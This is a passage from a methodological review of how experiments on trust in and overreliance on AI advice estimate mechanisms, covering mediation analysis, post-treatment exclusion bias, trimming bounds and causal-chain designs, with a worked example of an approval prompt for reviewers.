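| Matschak and colleagues | Competence-based trust | Whether the AI is capable and knowledgeable about car prices |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Trust | Whether people would trust the advice in the situation described |
| Kapadia and colleagues | Intended reliance | Whether people would feel comfortable following the advice |

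Yazan and colleagues treat feeling comfortable relying on an AI as trust, while Kapadia and colleagues treat almost the same feeling as reliance. When a survey asks two such similar questions, a strong correlation between them partly shows that people answer consistently. In the financial study, the final model explained 83% of the variance in intended reliance, mostly through trust and the other ratings of the same advice. In Spillner and colleagues' study of student records, where participants made actual decisions, trust shared only about 6% of its variance with agreement. The two studies differ in many ways, but overlapping questions probably explain some of the gap.

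The name of a scale can also mislead. The "competent trust" questions are about honesty, and an honest assistant can still be wrong about floods. Yazan and colleagues found that competent and emotional trust were related to persuasion in opposite directions. They measured persuasion as how far a participant's confidence in the experts fell during the chat. The standardised coefficient was 0.196 for competent trust and −0.200 for emotional trust. Each coefficient is the difference in persuasion, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that type of trust when the other predictors are held constant. If the researchers had averaged the two scales into a single trust score, they would probably have found almost no link between trust and persuasion.

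Measures of reliance vary too. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected subjective ratings as well as behavioural data, but only five used a Trust in Automation scale and four used another rating of perceived trust. Ten experiments used the broad definition of overreliance, and another ten used the narrower one, which excludes errors the person had already made before seeing the advice. The choice of definition can change how strongly trust appears to predict overreliance. Someone may trust an AI because it tends to agree with them, including when both are wrong, and only the broad definition counts those shared errors.

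Some researchers go further and treat following advice as "demonstrated trust". A claim that trust explains reliance is then circular.

### Trust ratings that come after the decision

Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after the final decision, and Matschak and colleagues asked after all twelve car-price judgments. Kapadia and colleagues asked about trust and intended reliance in the same set of ten questions about each piece of advice. So none of them measured trust before the behaviour or intention it was meant to explain. A participant who has just changed an answer because of an AI's advice has some reason to report that the AI deserves trust.

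As the reversed analysis of the 400 reviewers showed, statistical fit cannot settle whether trust or reliance came first. In *Revisiting Equivalent Structural Models Through the Mediation Models’ Markov Equivalence Class*, Cintron and Thoemmes (2026) count 109 causal diagrams without feedback loops that are compatible with the same data on a treatment, a mediator and an outcome, if unmeasured common causes are possible. Random assignment rules out all but five, because chance alone determined the treatment. Trust may affect reliance, reliance may affect trust, the two may only share a cause, or a shared cause may operate alongside an effect in either direction.

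The car-price experiment shows how much this ambiguity can matter. Participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Matschak and colleagues had altered the input data so that half the AI's answers were wrong. Of the 200 participants, 102 chosen at random also saw how each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. Nobody learned the correct prices. After the last car, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

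The main outcome was the number of times a participant gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Matschak and colleagues fitted a structural equation model in which explanations affect perceived transparency, and perceived transparency affects these wrong switches both directly and through trust and responsibility:

| Path | Standardised estimate |
|---|---|
| Explanations to perceived transparency | 0.192 |
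| Perceived transparency to wrong switches, directly | −0.255 |
| Perceived transparency to wrong switches, through trust | 0.211 |
| Perceived transparency to wrong switches, through responsibility | 0.217 |
| Perceived transparency to wrong switches, in total | 0.173 |

They call this "competitive mediation" because the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. They interpret this to mean that transparency helps people reject wrong advice but also leads them to trust the AI and hand responsibility to it, and that the harm from this outweighs the benefit.

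The experiment randomised who saw explanations but not perceived transparency, so random assignment supports only the comparison between people who saw explanations and people who did not. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.105 with wrong switches and at 0.097 with trust. Neither correlation was statistically significant, which would require about 0.14 with 200 participants. The first correlation amounts to about 0.3 extra wrong switches per person (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 0.7), compared with a sample average of one. Explanations may well have increased overreliance, but the experiment did not establish this.

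The competing effects come almost entirely from correlations among people's answers. An ordinary regression of wrong switches on the three ratings, calculated from the published correlations without using who saw explanations, gives −0.26 for transparency, 0.26 for trust and 0.31 for responsibility. The full model gives −0.255, 0.265 and 0.327. The same correlations could arise if behaviour shaped the ratings. Someone who had repeatedly replaced their own answers with the AI's could reasonably say afterwards that the AI was responsible for the outcome.

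The apparent benefit of transparency is also fragile. Perceived transparency alone correlated with slightly more wrong switches (0.139). It was associated with fewer wrong switches only after controlling for trust and attributions of responsibility. Trust and perceived transparency correlated at 0.774, so few people in the sample rated the AI high on one and low on the other.

Matschak and colleagues tested two alternative models, in which trust and responsibility interacted or influenced each other, and preferred their own because it fitted better. Neither alternative allowed switching to influence trust, and comparing model fit could not have ruled out that influence. The randomised comparison does show that explanations made the AI seem more transparent.

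Asking about trust before each decision would prevent the decision from influencing the rating. It would not remove causes that affect both, and the question might make people more careful.

### Causes that trust and reliance share

In the financial experiment, one likely shared cause is visible in the data. Each participant read four dilemmas, about topics such as credit card debt and emergency savings, and rated one piece of advice on each. Kapadia and colleagues kept the facts and the recommendation the same but randomly varied the style, so that the advice read as if it came from an AI assistant, a financial planner or an online community. They also randomised whether participants saw a correct source label, a false one or none. They then fitted regressions that allowed each participant a different average rating, adding groups of ratings one at a time.

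Trust in the advice was the strongest predictor of intended reliance (coefficient 0.594). However, general trust in AI predicted both trust in the advice (0.202) and intended reliance (0.227). People who trust AI in general may give higher ratings on both questions, even if trusting a particular piece of advice doesn't make them more willing to follow it.

By itself, this attitude probably explains little of the link. If it raised both ratings by the amounts reported, it would add only about 0.05 (0.202 × 0.227) to the correlation between them. Kapadia and colleagues also found that the main associations held when they compared different ratings by the same person. When participants trusted one piece of advice more than another, they were more willing to follow it. A stable personal trait can't produce that pattern, because it is the same for all four pieces of advice.

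Other shared causes vary from one piece of advice to the next. A participant who already believes in paying off debt first will tend to trust advice to do so and be comfortable following it. People who found a dilemma familiar gave higher ratings of both trust and intended reliance. Kapadia and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations, not causal mediation.

The randomised comparisons support a claim about the effects of style. Participants found expert-style advice clearer, better reasoned and more relevant than AI-style advice, by a third of a standard deviation on a combined measure. In a separate task, 47.4% ranked the expert version first and 23.5% ranked the AI version first. Expert style also raised trust, but this difference was no longer detectable once the regression included ratings of the advice's quality and other features. Either mediation or confounding among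 the ratings would produce that result. Participants also only said what they would be comfortable doing, so even a causal link from trust to intended reliance would not show what people do with real money.

Shared causes can also make trust look less important than it is. In the flood-defence experiment, people who rated their own AI literacy highly reported less competent trust (−0.135) but followed the chatbot more often (0.176). Agreeable people reported more competent trust (0.138) but followed it less often (−0.142). Leaving out either characteristic would have slightly weakened the estimated link between trust and reliance.

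Yazan and colleagues controlled for both, along with other personality traits and how often people used chatbots. In their model of reliance, which also included the participant's initial decision, the coefficient was 0.209 for competent trust (p = .040) and 0.114 for emotional trust (p = .243). The controls can remove only what was measured, and on the AI literacy scale people reported how familiar they were with terms such as "hallucination" and "token", so their scores may reflect confidence as much as knowledge. Yazan and colleagues write that, because they measured trust after the decision, these associations do not establish trust as a mechanism.

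### Showing only that the treatment changed trust

Researchers who doubt mediation analysis often use a simpler argument. They show that the treatment changed the suspected mediator and take this as a sign that the mediator helps explain the effect on the outcome. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, call this an intermediate outcome test. The test is appealing because random assignment lets researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the mediator without assuming anything about confounding between mediator and outcome.

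Blackwell and colleagues examined 487 empirical papers that three leading political science journals published in 2022 and 2023, and found at least one quantitative test of a mechanism in 161 of them. Only 16 of the 161 used formal mediation analysis, while roughly 40% used an intermediate outcome test. Blackwell and colleagues use the term "assumption smuggling" for presenting evidence that supports a claim only under strong, undisclosed assumptions.

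The same inference could fail for the risk cards that Zhou and colleagues tested on people considering health chatbots. Even if the cards lowered trust on average, and too much trust leads to overreliance on average, it does not follow that the cards reduce overreliance by lowering trust, because the people whose trust fell may not be the people whose decisions depend on trust.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when trust is simply high or low. Let R be the share of reviewers whose trust the approval prompt raises from low to high, and F the share whose trust it lowers from high to low. Then:

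effect on average trust = R − F

indirect effect = R × (effect of high trust on acceptance among those whose trust rises) − F × (effect of high trust on acceptance among those whose trust falls)

Suppose the prompt lowers trust in 30 of every 100 reviewers and doesn't change it in the other 70. Suppose also that 50 of those 70 would accept a faulty recommendation if their trust were high and reject it otherwise, while trust doesn't affect the decisions of the first 30. The prompt then has a large average effect on trust, and trust has a large average effect on acceptance, but the prompt's indirect effect on acceptance through trust is zero.

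An average change of zero can be just as misleading. Suppose the stated error rate lowers trust among 20 of 100 reviewers and raises it among 20 others, so that R and F are both 20%. If those who lose trust all stop accepting the recommendation and those who gain it make the same decision they would have made anyway, acceptance falls by 20 points. The whole fall occurs through trust, although average trust has not changed.

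Blackwell and colleagues show that with random assignment alone, an intermediate outcome test can neither establish nor rule out an indirect effect. Even when they also assume that the treatment never moves anyone's mediator in the unexpected direction and that the mediator raises the outcome on average, the range of possible indirect effects still includes zero.

They applied these results to an experiment in which about 500 Chilean students either toured a museum about the Pinochet dictatorship or did not. The tour increased the share of students reporting strong negative emotions by 46 percentage points and the share strongly supporting democratic institutions by 15 points. The original researchers suggested that the emotional experience was an important mechanism. With random assignment alone, the indirect effect through negative emotions could be anywhere from −22 to +80 points.

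If the treatment moves the mediator in only one direction, the test can at least limit the size of the indirect effect, because only people whose mediator changes can contribute to it. A prompt that lowers trust in 5 of every 100 reviewers and raises it in none cannot change acceptance through trust by more than 5 points either way. Blackwell and colleagues calculated such a limit for an experiment in which people read and summarised a story about a member of a disliked group. The exercise raised concern about the group's suffering by 4 points. Assuming that it lowered no one's concern narrowed the range of possible indirect effects from between −39 and +50 points to between about −5 and +4.

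Researchers can look for evidence against this assumption by estimating the treatment's effect on the mediator in different subgroups. In the story experiment, Blackwell and colleagues estimated effects in the opposite direction for some subgroups, so they consider the wider range more appropriate. They found no such subgroups in the museum experiment, but that does not prove the assumption, because people within a subgroup may still differ.

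Kwon and Roth learn more from similar data by asking whether the mediator explains the entire effect. Blackwell and colleagues find that question less interesting when a treatment probably works in several ways, as the approval prompt may. The answer can still help someone designing a safeguard. If at least some share of reviewers must have changed their decisions without a change in trust, then keeping only the part of the prompt that lowers trust could lose some of its benefit.

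### What a null mediation result can show

A null mediation result is most informative when there is a clear effect to explain. In the flood-defence experiment, when the chatbot did not tailor its explanations to the participant's background, making it warm, with praise and emojis, reduced its persuasiveness by 0.157 standard deviations (the total effect). Yazan and colleagues estimated that the indirect effect through the two kinds of trust was −0.007 (95% interval −0.026 to 0.008). If their model is right, trust explains at most about a sixth of the estimated loss of persuasiveness.

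Confounding also threatens this result less than it would a positive one, because the bias grows with the treatment's effect on trust, and the estimated effect here was small.

The results for reliance are less informative because neither warmth nor tailoring had a detectable effect for trust to explain. In every group, between 54% and 60% of participants who initially approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The estimated indirect effects through trust were again close to zero. These results provide little evidence about whether trust affects reliance, because warmth and tailoring barely changed trust. A different intervention, such as a history of visible errors, might lower trust substantially and lead people to follow the chatbot less.

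Trust may also have changed even though the effect was not statistically significant. Tailoring lowered competent trust by an estimated 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from a fall of almost 0.5 to a rise of about 0.1. The largest fall in that interval would nearly match the half-point drop in the approval-prompt example. An average near zero could also combine higher trust among people who liked the personal references with lower trust among people who found them manipulative.

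The same caution applies to Spillner and colleagues' finding that answering before seeing the AI's prediction increased overreliance without a significant overall change in trust. To conclude that trust played no part in the harm, researchers would need a narrow interval around zero for the effect on trust, and good reason to think that answering first did not raise some people's trust while lowering others'. They would also need a questionnaire that measures the kind of trust that affects whether people accept a prediction.

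## What goes wrong when participants who fail a check are excluded

Controlling for trust undermines a randomised comparison because the treatment has already changed some of the trust ratings. Excluding participants who fail a check causes the same problem, even if the researcher runs no regression, because it limits the comparison to those who passed, and the treatment may have changed who passed.

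Researchers usually have a sensible reason for excluding participants who fail a check. People who take online experiments for small payments often hurry, and some skip the text that researchers want to test. A manipulation check is a question asked after the treatment to see whether participants noticed or understood it. In the approval-prompt experiment, researchers might ask whether the approval screen stated the AI's error rate. A reviewer who never read the error rate can reveal little about the effect of reading it, so excluding that reviewer seems to give a cleaner test. Researchers also exclude people who fail attention checks, such as a questionnaire item that tells them which answer to select, or comprehension checks on the instructions.

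Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had dropped participants who failed a check. Some of the articles had appeared in leading journals of political science, psychology and marketing. Articles were often unclear about what had been done, so Aronow, Baron and Pinson emailed researchers to ask about 42 articles. Of these, 28 had dropped people because of a check or something else measured after the treatment.

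### A prompt that has no effect

Suppose the approval prompt changes nobody's decisions. Each of the 400 reviewers judges ten faulty recommendations. Careful reviewers accept four and careless reviewers accept eight, whether or not they see the prompt. Random assignment puts 100 careful and 100 careless reviewers in each group, so both groups accept 60% of the faulty recommendations and the total effect is zero.

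After the last decision, every reviewer answers the question about the error rate. Reviewers without the prompt all answer correctly that the screen did not show one, including careless reviewers who hardly looked at it. 50 careless reviewers with the prompt wrongly give the same answer. If researchers drop those 50, the prompt group has 100 careful and 50 careless reviewers left, who accept 53.3% on average. The other group still accepts 60%, so the prompt seems to have reduced acceptance by 6.7 points.

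An alert reader might notice that 25% of one group failed and nobody in the other did. Equal failure rates would look more reassuring. But suppose that 50 careful reviewers without the prompt also fail, perhaps because they read an accuracy figure in the training material and remember it as part of the screen. Each group now loses 50 of its 200 reviewers, and the false benefit doubles:

| Reviewers who fail and are dropped | Left without the prompt | Left with the prompt | Apparent effect |
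|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 careful, 100 careless: 60% | 100 careful, 100 careless: 60% | 0 |
| 50 careless with the prompt | 100 careful, 100 careless: 60% | 100 careful, 50 careless: 53.3% | −6.7 points |
| 50 careless with the prompt, 50 careful without it | 50 careful, 100 careless: 66.7% | 100 careful, 50 careless: 53.3% | −13.3 points |

A different check could bias the result in the opposite direction. If seeing the prompt made careful reviewers more likely to fail the check, excluding those who failed would make a useless prompt look harmful and could hide the benefit of a useful one.

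Careless reviewers in this example approve twice as many faulty recommendations as careful ones, so they are the people an oversight intervention most needs to reach. They are also the people this check is most likely to remove from the prompt group.

### Always-passers

Aronow and colleagues ask what researchers could be trying to estimate when they exclude participants who fail a check. One natural answer is the effect on always-passers, who would pass the check in either condition. Let S(1) be 1 if a reviewer would pass with the prompt and 0 if not, and let S(0) be the corresponding value without the prompt. Always-passers have S(1) = S(0) = 1. Researchers cannot identify them, because each reviewer takes the check in only one condition.

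In each group, the reviewers who pass the check are a mixture of always-passers, who would pass with or without the prompt, and people who would have failed in the other group. Excluding those who fail means comparing these two mixtures. When 50 reviewers fail in each group of the example, the always-passers in each group are 50 careful and 50 careless reviewers, who accept 60% with or without the prompt. The difference between the acceptance rates after exclusion, 53.3% and 66.7%, is not the prompt's effect on them or on anyone else.

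If researchers keep every participant, random assignment identifies the total effect (a large enough sample would reveal it) without any assumption about the check. The effect on always-passers is not identified in general, but exclusion estimates it correctly if the treatment never changes whether anyone passes, that is, if S(1) equals S(0) for every participant. A check that comes before the treatment always meets this condition.

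For later checks, data can disprove the condition but not prove it. If failure rates differ between groups by more than chance would allow, or if the people who pass differ between groups in age, experience or anything else measured beforehand, the treatment must have changed some people's check results. But Aronow and colleagues prove that neither equal failure rates nor matching background characteristics are enough to justify exclusion. If carefulness is unrelated to age and experience, the people who pass in each group will match well on both even when two-thirds of them are careful in one group and only one-third in the other.

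Without the condition, researchers can still calculate a range that must contain the effect on always-passers in a very large sample. Some of the reviewers who pass with the prompt would have failed without it. Their share of those who pass with the prompt can be no larger than:

failure rate without the prompt / pass rate with the prompt

Researchers cut that share from the top of the prompt group's results to find the lowest average that always-passers could have, and from the bottom to find the highest. They then do the same for the group without the prompt, swapping the two conditions in the formula.

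In the case where only the 50 careless reviewers with the prompt fail, nobody fails without the prompt, so everyone who passes with it is an always-passer. Always-passers with the prompt therefore accept 53.3%. In the group without the prompt, the share to cut is 25% / 100%, or 50 of the 200 reviewers. Cutting the 50 who accept most leaves 100 careful and 50 careless reviewers, who accept 53.3% on average. Cutting the 50 who accept least leaves 50 careful and 100 careless reviewers, who accept 66.7% on average. The effect on always-passers therefore lies between −13.3 and 0 points. The estimate after exclusion, −6.7, is in the middle of this range, but nothing in the data favors it over the true value of zero.

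The range widens quickly as more people fail. When 25% fail in each group, the share to cut is a third in both groups, and the range runs from −40 to 0 points. The range also widens when results vary more from person to person. If each reviewer had judged only one faulty recommendation, everyone would score either 0% or 100%. The range for the case with 50 failures would then be −26.7 to +6.7 points, so the effect could go in either direction. If the failure rates in two groups add up to 100% or more, there may be no always-passers, and the method gives no useful limits.

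Aronow and colleagues also simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. The bias from exclusion grew as more people failed the check, even when equal numbers failed in each group. It also grew as the people who would pass only with the treatment differed more from those who would pass only without it.

### Two survey experiments and a count

To see how much exclusion matters in practice, Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on American attitudes to nuclear weapons. Participants read about a possible strike on an Al Qaeda laboratory in Syria. A nuclear strike was expected to be 90% effective, and a conventional strike 90%, 70% or 45% effective, depending on the condition. In the original study, support for the nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional strike became less effective. The 45% condition was the only one in which a clear majority both approved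 of the nuclear strike and preferred it.

The original researchers asked participants whether the article described nuclear weapons as equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective, and excluded anyone who answered incorrectly. The replication recruited 2,733 people and kept those who failed the check. With everyone included, support in the 70% condition was practically the same as in the 45% condition. Some people who read about the 70% option thought the nuclear one was much more effective, but the expected answer was "moderately". They failed the check because the treatment affected them more strongly than the researchers intended. Excluding such people had made support look more sensitive to the exact figures than it was. The replication strengthened the original conclusion that many Americans will support using nuclear weapons if they work better.

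In the replication, two conditions also had similar failure rates but different kinds of people failing. In the 90% condition, 6.4% of participants failed, and 24.9% of those who failed were women. In the 45% condition, 7.5% failed, and 63.7% of them were women. Each group of people who failed probably numbered only a few dozen, so the percentages of women are rough, but the gap is large. The ranges for always-passers overlapped in all the conditions, so the data could not fully distinguish one condition from another for them. Aronow and colleagues could not calculate ranges for the original study because they did not know how many people its researchers had dropped.

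In that case exclusion weakened a finding that was probably right, but it can also support a hypothesis that is probably wrong. Varaine (2022), in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, describes an experiment in which participants read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, and then said which the story had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy. Dropping the people who failed would therefore tend to leave pessimists in the decline group and optimists in the prosperity group. Any existing difference of opinion between pessimists and optimists could then look like an effect of the story.

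A trust experiment could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose researchers give people either a reliable or an unreliable AI system and afterwards ask which kind they had. People who already trusted AI will be more likely to say their system was reliable. If researchers exclude everyone who answers incorrectly, they will keep more of these people in the reliable group than in the unreliable one, and reliability will appear to raise trust even if nobody's trust changed.

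In *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres reviewed all 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers had conditioned on a post-treatment variable, meaning one measured after random assignment that the treatment could have changed. Sixteen articles controlled for such a variable in a statistical model, eleven dropped or separated participants based on one, and eight did both. In nine of the 75, the researchers' own results showed that the treatment had affected the variable. All 35 articles were exposed to the bias that this conditioning can cause, but we can't tell from these counts how many reached wrong conclusions. In some of the articles, participants had left the study of their own accord.

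### Exclusion rules in human-AI studies

Researchers who study people and AI handle failed checks very differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser that either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, asked people how willing they were to pledge money to crowdfunding projects whose creators disclosed their use of AI in different styles. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine being a patient as they watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for blood clots, with or without an AI system to catch mistakes. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked people to judge the logic of news comments with different labels about who had written them.

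| Study | When participants took the check | What it asked | Excluded from the main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolczynski and colleagues | After the instructions for their own condition, before the first decision | When the AI would give advice | 145 of 600, including people who failed a later attention check or a bot check |
| Wang and Liang | After the disclosure, before the question about pledging | Whether the disclosure was high or low on the feature being tested | 52 of 318 |
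| Kim and colleagues | After the video, before the ratings | A detail of the video, which depended on the condition | 4 of 170, including any with poor-quality responses |
| Nahar and colleagues | After all 32 judgments, before the ratings of trust | Who had written the comments | None of 505 |

All four checks came after random assignment and after at least part of the treatment, so the treatment could have influenced who passed.

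Wang and Liang's check most resembles the one about the economy. They ran four small experiments, each with two versions of a disclosure. The versions differed in how much the creator relied on AI, how explicit the text was, how authentic it sounded or how positive its tone was. The check asked participants for their own impression of that feature. A participant who found a statement insincere when it was meant to sound authentic may have paid close attention and disagreed with the researchers.

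Excluding people who disagree can exaggerate an effect. In the authenticity experiment, 36 of the 41 people who read the high-authenticity version passed, as did 30 of the 39 who read the low-authenticity version. Among those who passed, average willingness to pledge was 4.3 and 2.7 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 1.6. People who find a disclosure authentic are presumably more willing to back the project, whichever version they read. If the people dropped from each group would have answered like those who stayed in the other group, counting everyone would give averages of about 4.1 and 3.1, a difference of only 1.0.

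Wang and Liang report that the results remained "highly consistent" when they included everyone. This is good evidence that exclusion did not create the effects, but weaker evidence about their size, because an effect could fall from 1.6 to 1.0 without changing direction or losing statistical significance.

Exclusion is a more serious worry in the study of an AI that withholds advice, because its main result depends on fairly small groups. The final sample included 60 self-described financial experts among the 242 people whose AI sometimes withheld advice, and 55 among the 213 whose AI always gave it. On the last two decisions, these experts accepted the AI's advice 53.3% of the time if it had sometimes withheld advice earlier, and 38.2% of the time if it had always given it. Among everyone else, withholding advice seemed to lower acceptance slightly, from 73.4% to 68.1%.

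Wolczynski and colleagues do not report how many people failed each check in each group. If they assigned about 300 people to each group, they lost 19% of the group with the selective adviser and 29% of the other, a difference too large to explain by chance. The two groups read different instructions and answered differently worded questions about them, so some difference would not be surprising.

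The researchers defend the exclusions on the grounds that they had registered the rules in advance, they had tested everyone on the instructions for their own condition, and the remaining groups looked alike. Registering a rule in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever one gives the best result, but the rule can still remove different kinds of people from each group. Testing people on their own instructions is also not fully even-handed, because someone who skipped the instructions but expected an AI adviser to answer every question would pass in one condition and fail in the other.

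Wolczynski and colleagues compared the groups on self-rated financial expertise, and on confidence and accuracy in the first two decisions, to show that the groups looked alike. The averages were almost identical. But only the expertise rating came before random assignment. Participants made the first two decisions after reading the instructions, which the researchers define as part of the treatment. None of the three measures shows how willing a person is to take advice, the characteristic most likely to distort this result.

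Another of their analyses comes closer to answering the objection. They controlled for how often people had accepted advice before the advice began to differ between the two conditions, and the effect of withholding advice still differed between experts and others (p = .027). This makes it less likely that exclusion had merely left more receptive experts in one group. But the analysis required participants to have given at least one wrong answer early on, so it covers only 228 of the 455, and those early decisions also came after the instructions.

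If each group started with 300 people and experts failed at the same rates as everyone else, the trimming method implies that the effect on experts who would pass in either condition could be anywhere from about −25 to +68 percentage points. This rough calculation treats all exclusions alike, although some may have been bots that should be excluded anyway. The extreme values are also unlikely, because they require everyone who would pass in only one condition to make the same choice. Even so, the 15-point gain among experts depends on an assumption about who failed. If the people who failed the comprehension check went on to finish the tasks, results that include them would be more convincing than results that leave them out.

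Kim and colleagues also used different check questions in different conditions. They asked participants about the technician's errors if they had seen any, and otherwise about a corresponding detail of the scan. This could exclude different kinds of people from each group, but only four people were excluded, too few to matter much. Continuous AI monitoring raised the technician's perceived expertise by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale compared with no AI, with about 55 people in each group. Even if all four excluded people had belonged to one group and had differed from its average by six points, including them would have moved that average by only 0.4 points.

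Nahar and colleagues kept everyone in the main analysis and then checked the results without those who failed. Their participants rated comments containing logical fallacies as much more logical when the label said that a person had written them, alone or with AI assistance. At the end, participants had to say which label they had seen:

| Label | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Human with AI assistance | 88.0% |
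| Human | 87.4% |
| AI | 86.4% |
| No label | 81.6% |
| AI with human assistance | 67.3% |

Some people in the group with the lowest score thought that the comments came from a human with AI assistance. Excluding participants who failed the check would have removed a third of this group, but only about an eighth of the group whose comments were actually labeled that way.

The main findings about fallacies and trust held among the 415 people who answered correctly, but one other result weakened. The full sample rated commenters described as humans with AI assistance higher overall than commenters described as AI with human assistance (3.63 vs. 3.23 on a five-point scale, p = .006). Among those who passed, the evidence for this difference was only suggestive (p = .072).

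Losing 45 of the 201 people in these two groups would alone have raised the p-value to about .025, even if the difference and the spread of answers had stayed the same. The p-value rose further than that, so the difference probably shrank too, to roughly 0.35 points. One might have expected exclusion to widen the difference, because people who mistook AI-led comments for human-led ones should have rated them more highly. Even with a good idea of why people failed the check, it is hard to predict which way excluding them will shift a result.

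### Whether inattentive participants hide real effects

Researchers who exclude people can reply that keeping everyone makes an effect harder to detect. If a quarter of reviewers never read the prompt and it has no effect on them, a fall of 20 points among the rest becomes an average fall of only 15 points across the whole group. To detect the smaller effect as reliably, a study would need about 78% more participants than one made up only of readers. A small study might miss the effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the prompt does not work even when people read it.

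This dilution is easier to manage than the bias that exclusion introduces. People whom the prompt does not affect can only pull the average effect towards zero, whereas exclusion produced a benefit of 13.3 points from a prompt that did nothing. Researchers can also make up for dilution by recruiting more people, but this does not reduce the bias from exclusion.

An organisation that introduces the prompt will also have inattentive reviewers. A prompt that works only on people who read it carefully may be a poor safeguard, and this weakness shows up as a small total effect.

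Dilution matters more when the effect on readers is harmful. If a low stated error rate reassures readers into accepting more faulty recommendations, including participants who didn't read it will make the harm to readers look smaller than it is. In that case, researchers should be slow to treat a small total effect as a sign of safety.

The argument from dilution also assumes that people who fail a check were unaffected by the treatment. In the nuclear weapons experiment, some of these people reacted more strongly than expected. A reviewer who could not remember the error rate still had to wait 20 seconds before approving anything, and may have used the time to look again.

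### Better ways to handle inattention

The simplest remedy is to report the total effect for all participants, along with the share who passed the check in each condition. The pass rates are also useful results. If only 40% of reviewers could recall the error rate and the prompt had little effect, designers would have reason to make the prompt more prominent before giving up on it. Researchers can add an analysis that excludes people who failed, as Nahar and colleagues did, as long as the comparison of all participants remains the main one.

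Researchers who want to study only attentive people can test attention before random assignment, as both Aronow and colleagues and Varaine recommend. They can then drop those who fail, or have them reread the instructions until they pass. Either way, researchers randomly assign only people who have passed, so the test doesn't bias the comparison between groups. The result applies only to people who can pass such a test, so it may be a poor guide to workplaces where tired reviewers approve recommendations late in the day.

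An early test can show that people are paying attention in general, but not whether they later read the prompt. Early tests work better for instructions. Wolczynski and colleagues could have described both kinds of AI adviser to everyone, tested whether people understood the difference, and only then told them which kind they would have. But participants would then know about the alternative, which might change how they react to their own adviser.

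Fewer people fail checks when the materials are clearer, so Aronow and colleagues recommend pilot studies to make treatments and checks easier to understand. Pilots do not always prevent large exclusions. Wolczynski and colleagues had tested versions of their instructions on 360 people and still excluded almost a quarter of the main sample, though not all for misunderstanding the instructions.

When the check has to come after the treatment and the question is the effect on always-passers, researchers can report the trimmed range. They need the pass rate in each condition and the results of those who passed. This works best with two conditions and few failures. With more conditions, the failure rates of all the others are added together in the numerator of the formula. To find the range for people who would identify the label correctly in all five conditions of *Label Over Logic?*, researchers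 would have to trim about 88% of those who passed in the group with the human label. If they compared only the two labels that mix human and AI work, they would trim 37% of one group and 18% of the other.

An earlier version of the method, by the economist David Lee, can narrow the range by assuming that the treatment never makes some people more likely to pass and others less likely. Researchers then need to cut only enough to make up the difference between the two pass rates. If the rates are equal, they cut nothing, so the assumption would justify exclusion whenever failure rates match. The assumption is false in the example with 50 failures in each group, because the prompt makes some careless reviewers fail and some careful reviewers pass. Relying on it there would make the false benefit of 13.3 points look like an exact answer.

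Other researchers use random assignment as an instrument to estimate the effect on people who took in the treatment. In the simplest case, nobody without the prompt fails the check, and the analyst divides the total effect by the share of the prompt group who passed. With a total effect of −15 points and a pass rate of 75%, the estimate is −20. This calculation assumes that the prompt has no effect on reviewers who fail the check. Aronow and colleagues advise caution because researchers cannot confirm this assumption from the data and usually cannot guarantee it by design. If the whole effect comes from the 20-second wait, which lowers acceptance by 15 points whether or not reviewers read the prompt, the true effect on always-passers is −15 points, and the estimate overstates it by a third.

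## Experiments that manipulate the suspected mechanism

Keeping every participant in the analysis protects the estimate of the approval prompt's total effect. To find out how the prompt works, researchers can also manipulate the suspected mediator. If they suspect that the prompt works by making people check more, they can vary the amount of checking directly and measure how decisions change.

### Two sound experiments and a wrong conclusion

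The simplest way to test a suspected mechanism by manipulating it takes two experiments. In the first, researchers randomise the treatment and show that it moves the mediator. In the second, usually with different participants, they move the mediator directly and show that the outcome changes. They then conclude that the treatment works through the mediator. Imai and colleagues call this the causal chain approach in *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* and point out that it can get even the direction of an indirect effect wrong.

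Suppose that there are two kinds of reviewers, in equal numbers. Compliant reviewers spend three more minutes checking when they see the prompt, but they catch one fault fewer for each extra minute. Hurried reviewers ignore the prompt, though they would catch three more faults for each extra minute they spent:

| | Extra minutes because of the prompt | Extra faults caught per extra minute | Extra faults caught through checking |
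|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant reviewers | 3 | −1 | −3 |
| Hurried reviewers | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

The first experiment would correctly find that the prompt makes reviewers check for 1.5 minutes longer on average, and the second that an extra minute of checking helps them catch one more fault on average. A researcher who combined these results would probably infer that the prompt helps reviewers catch about 1.5 more faults by making them check for longer. But the prompt makes them catch 1.5 fewer, because the only reviewers it causes to check for longer are those who catch fewer faults when they do.

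If a is the prompt's effect on a reviewer's checking time and b is the effect of an extra minute on the faults that reviewer catches, then:

average of (a × b) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance here is −3, and adding it to 1.5 gives −1.5. Neither experiment can estimate it, because one measures only how people respond to the prompt and the other only how they respond to extra checking. The chain gives the right answer if the prompt adds the same amount of time for everyone, or if an extra minute helps everyone equally.

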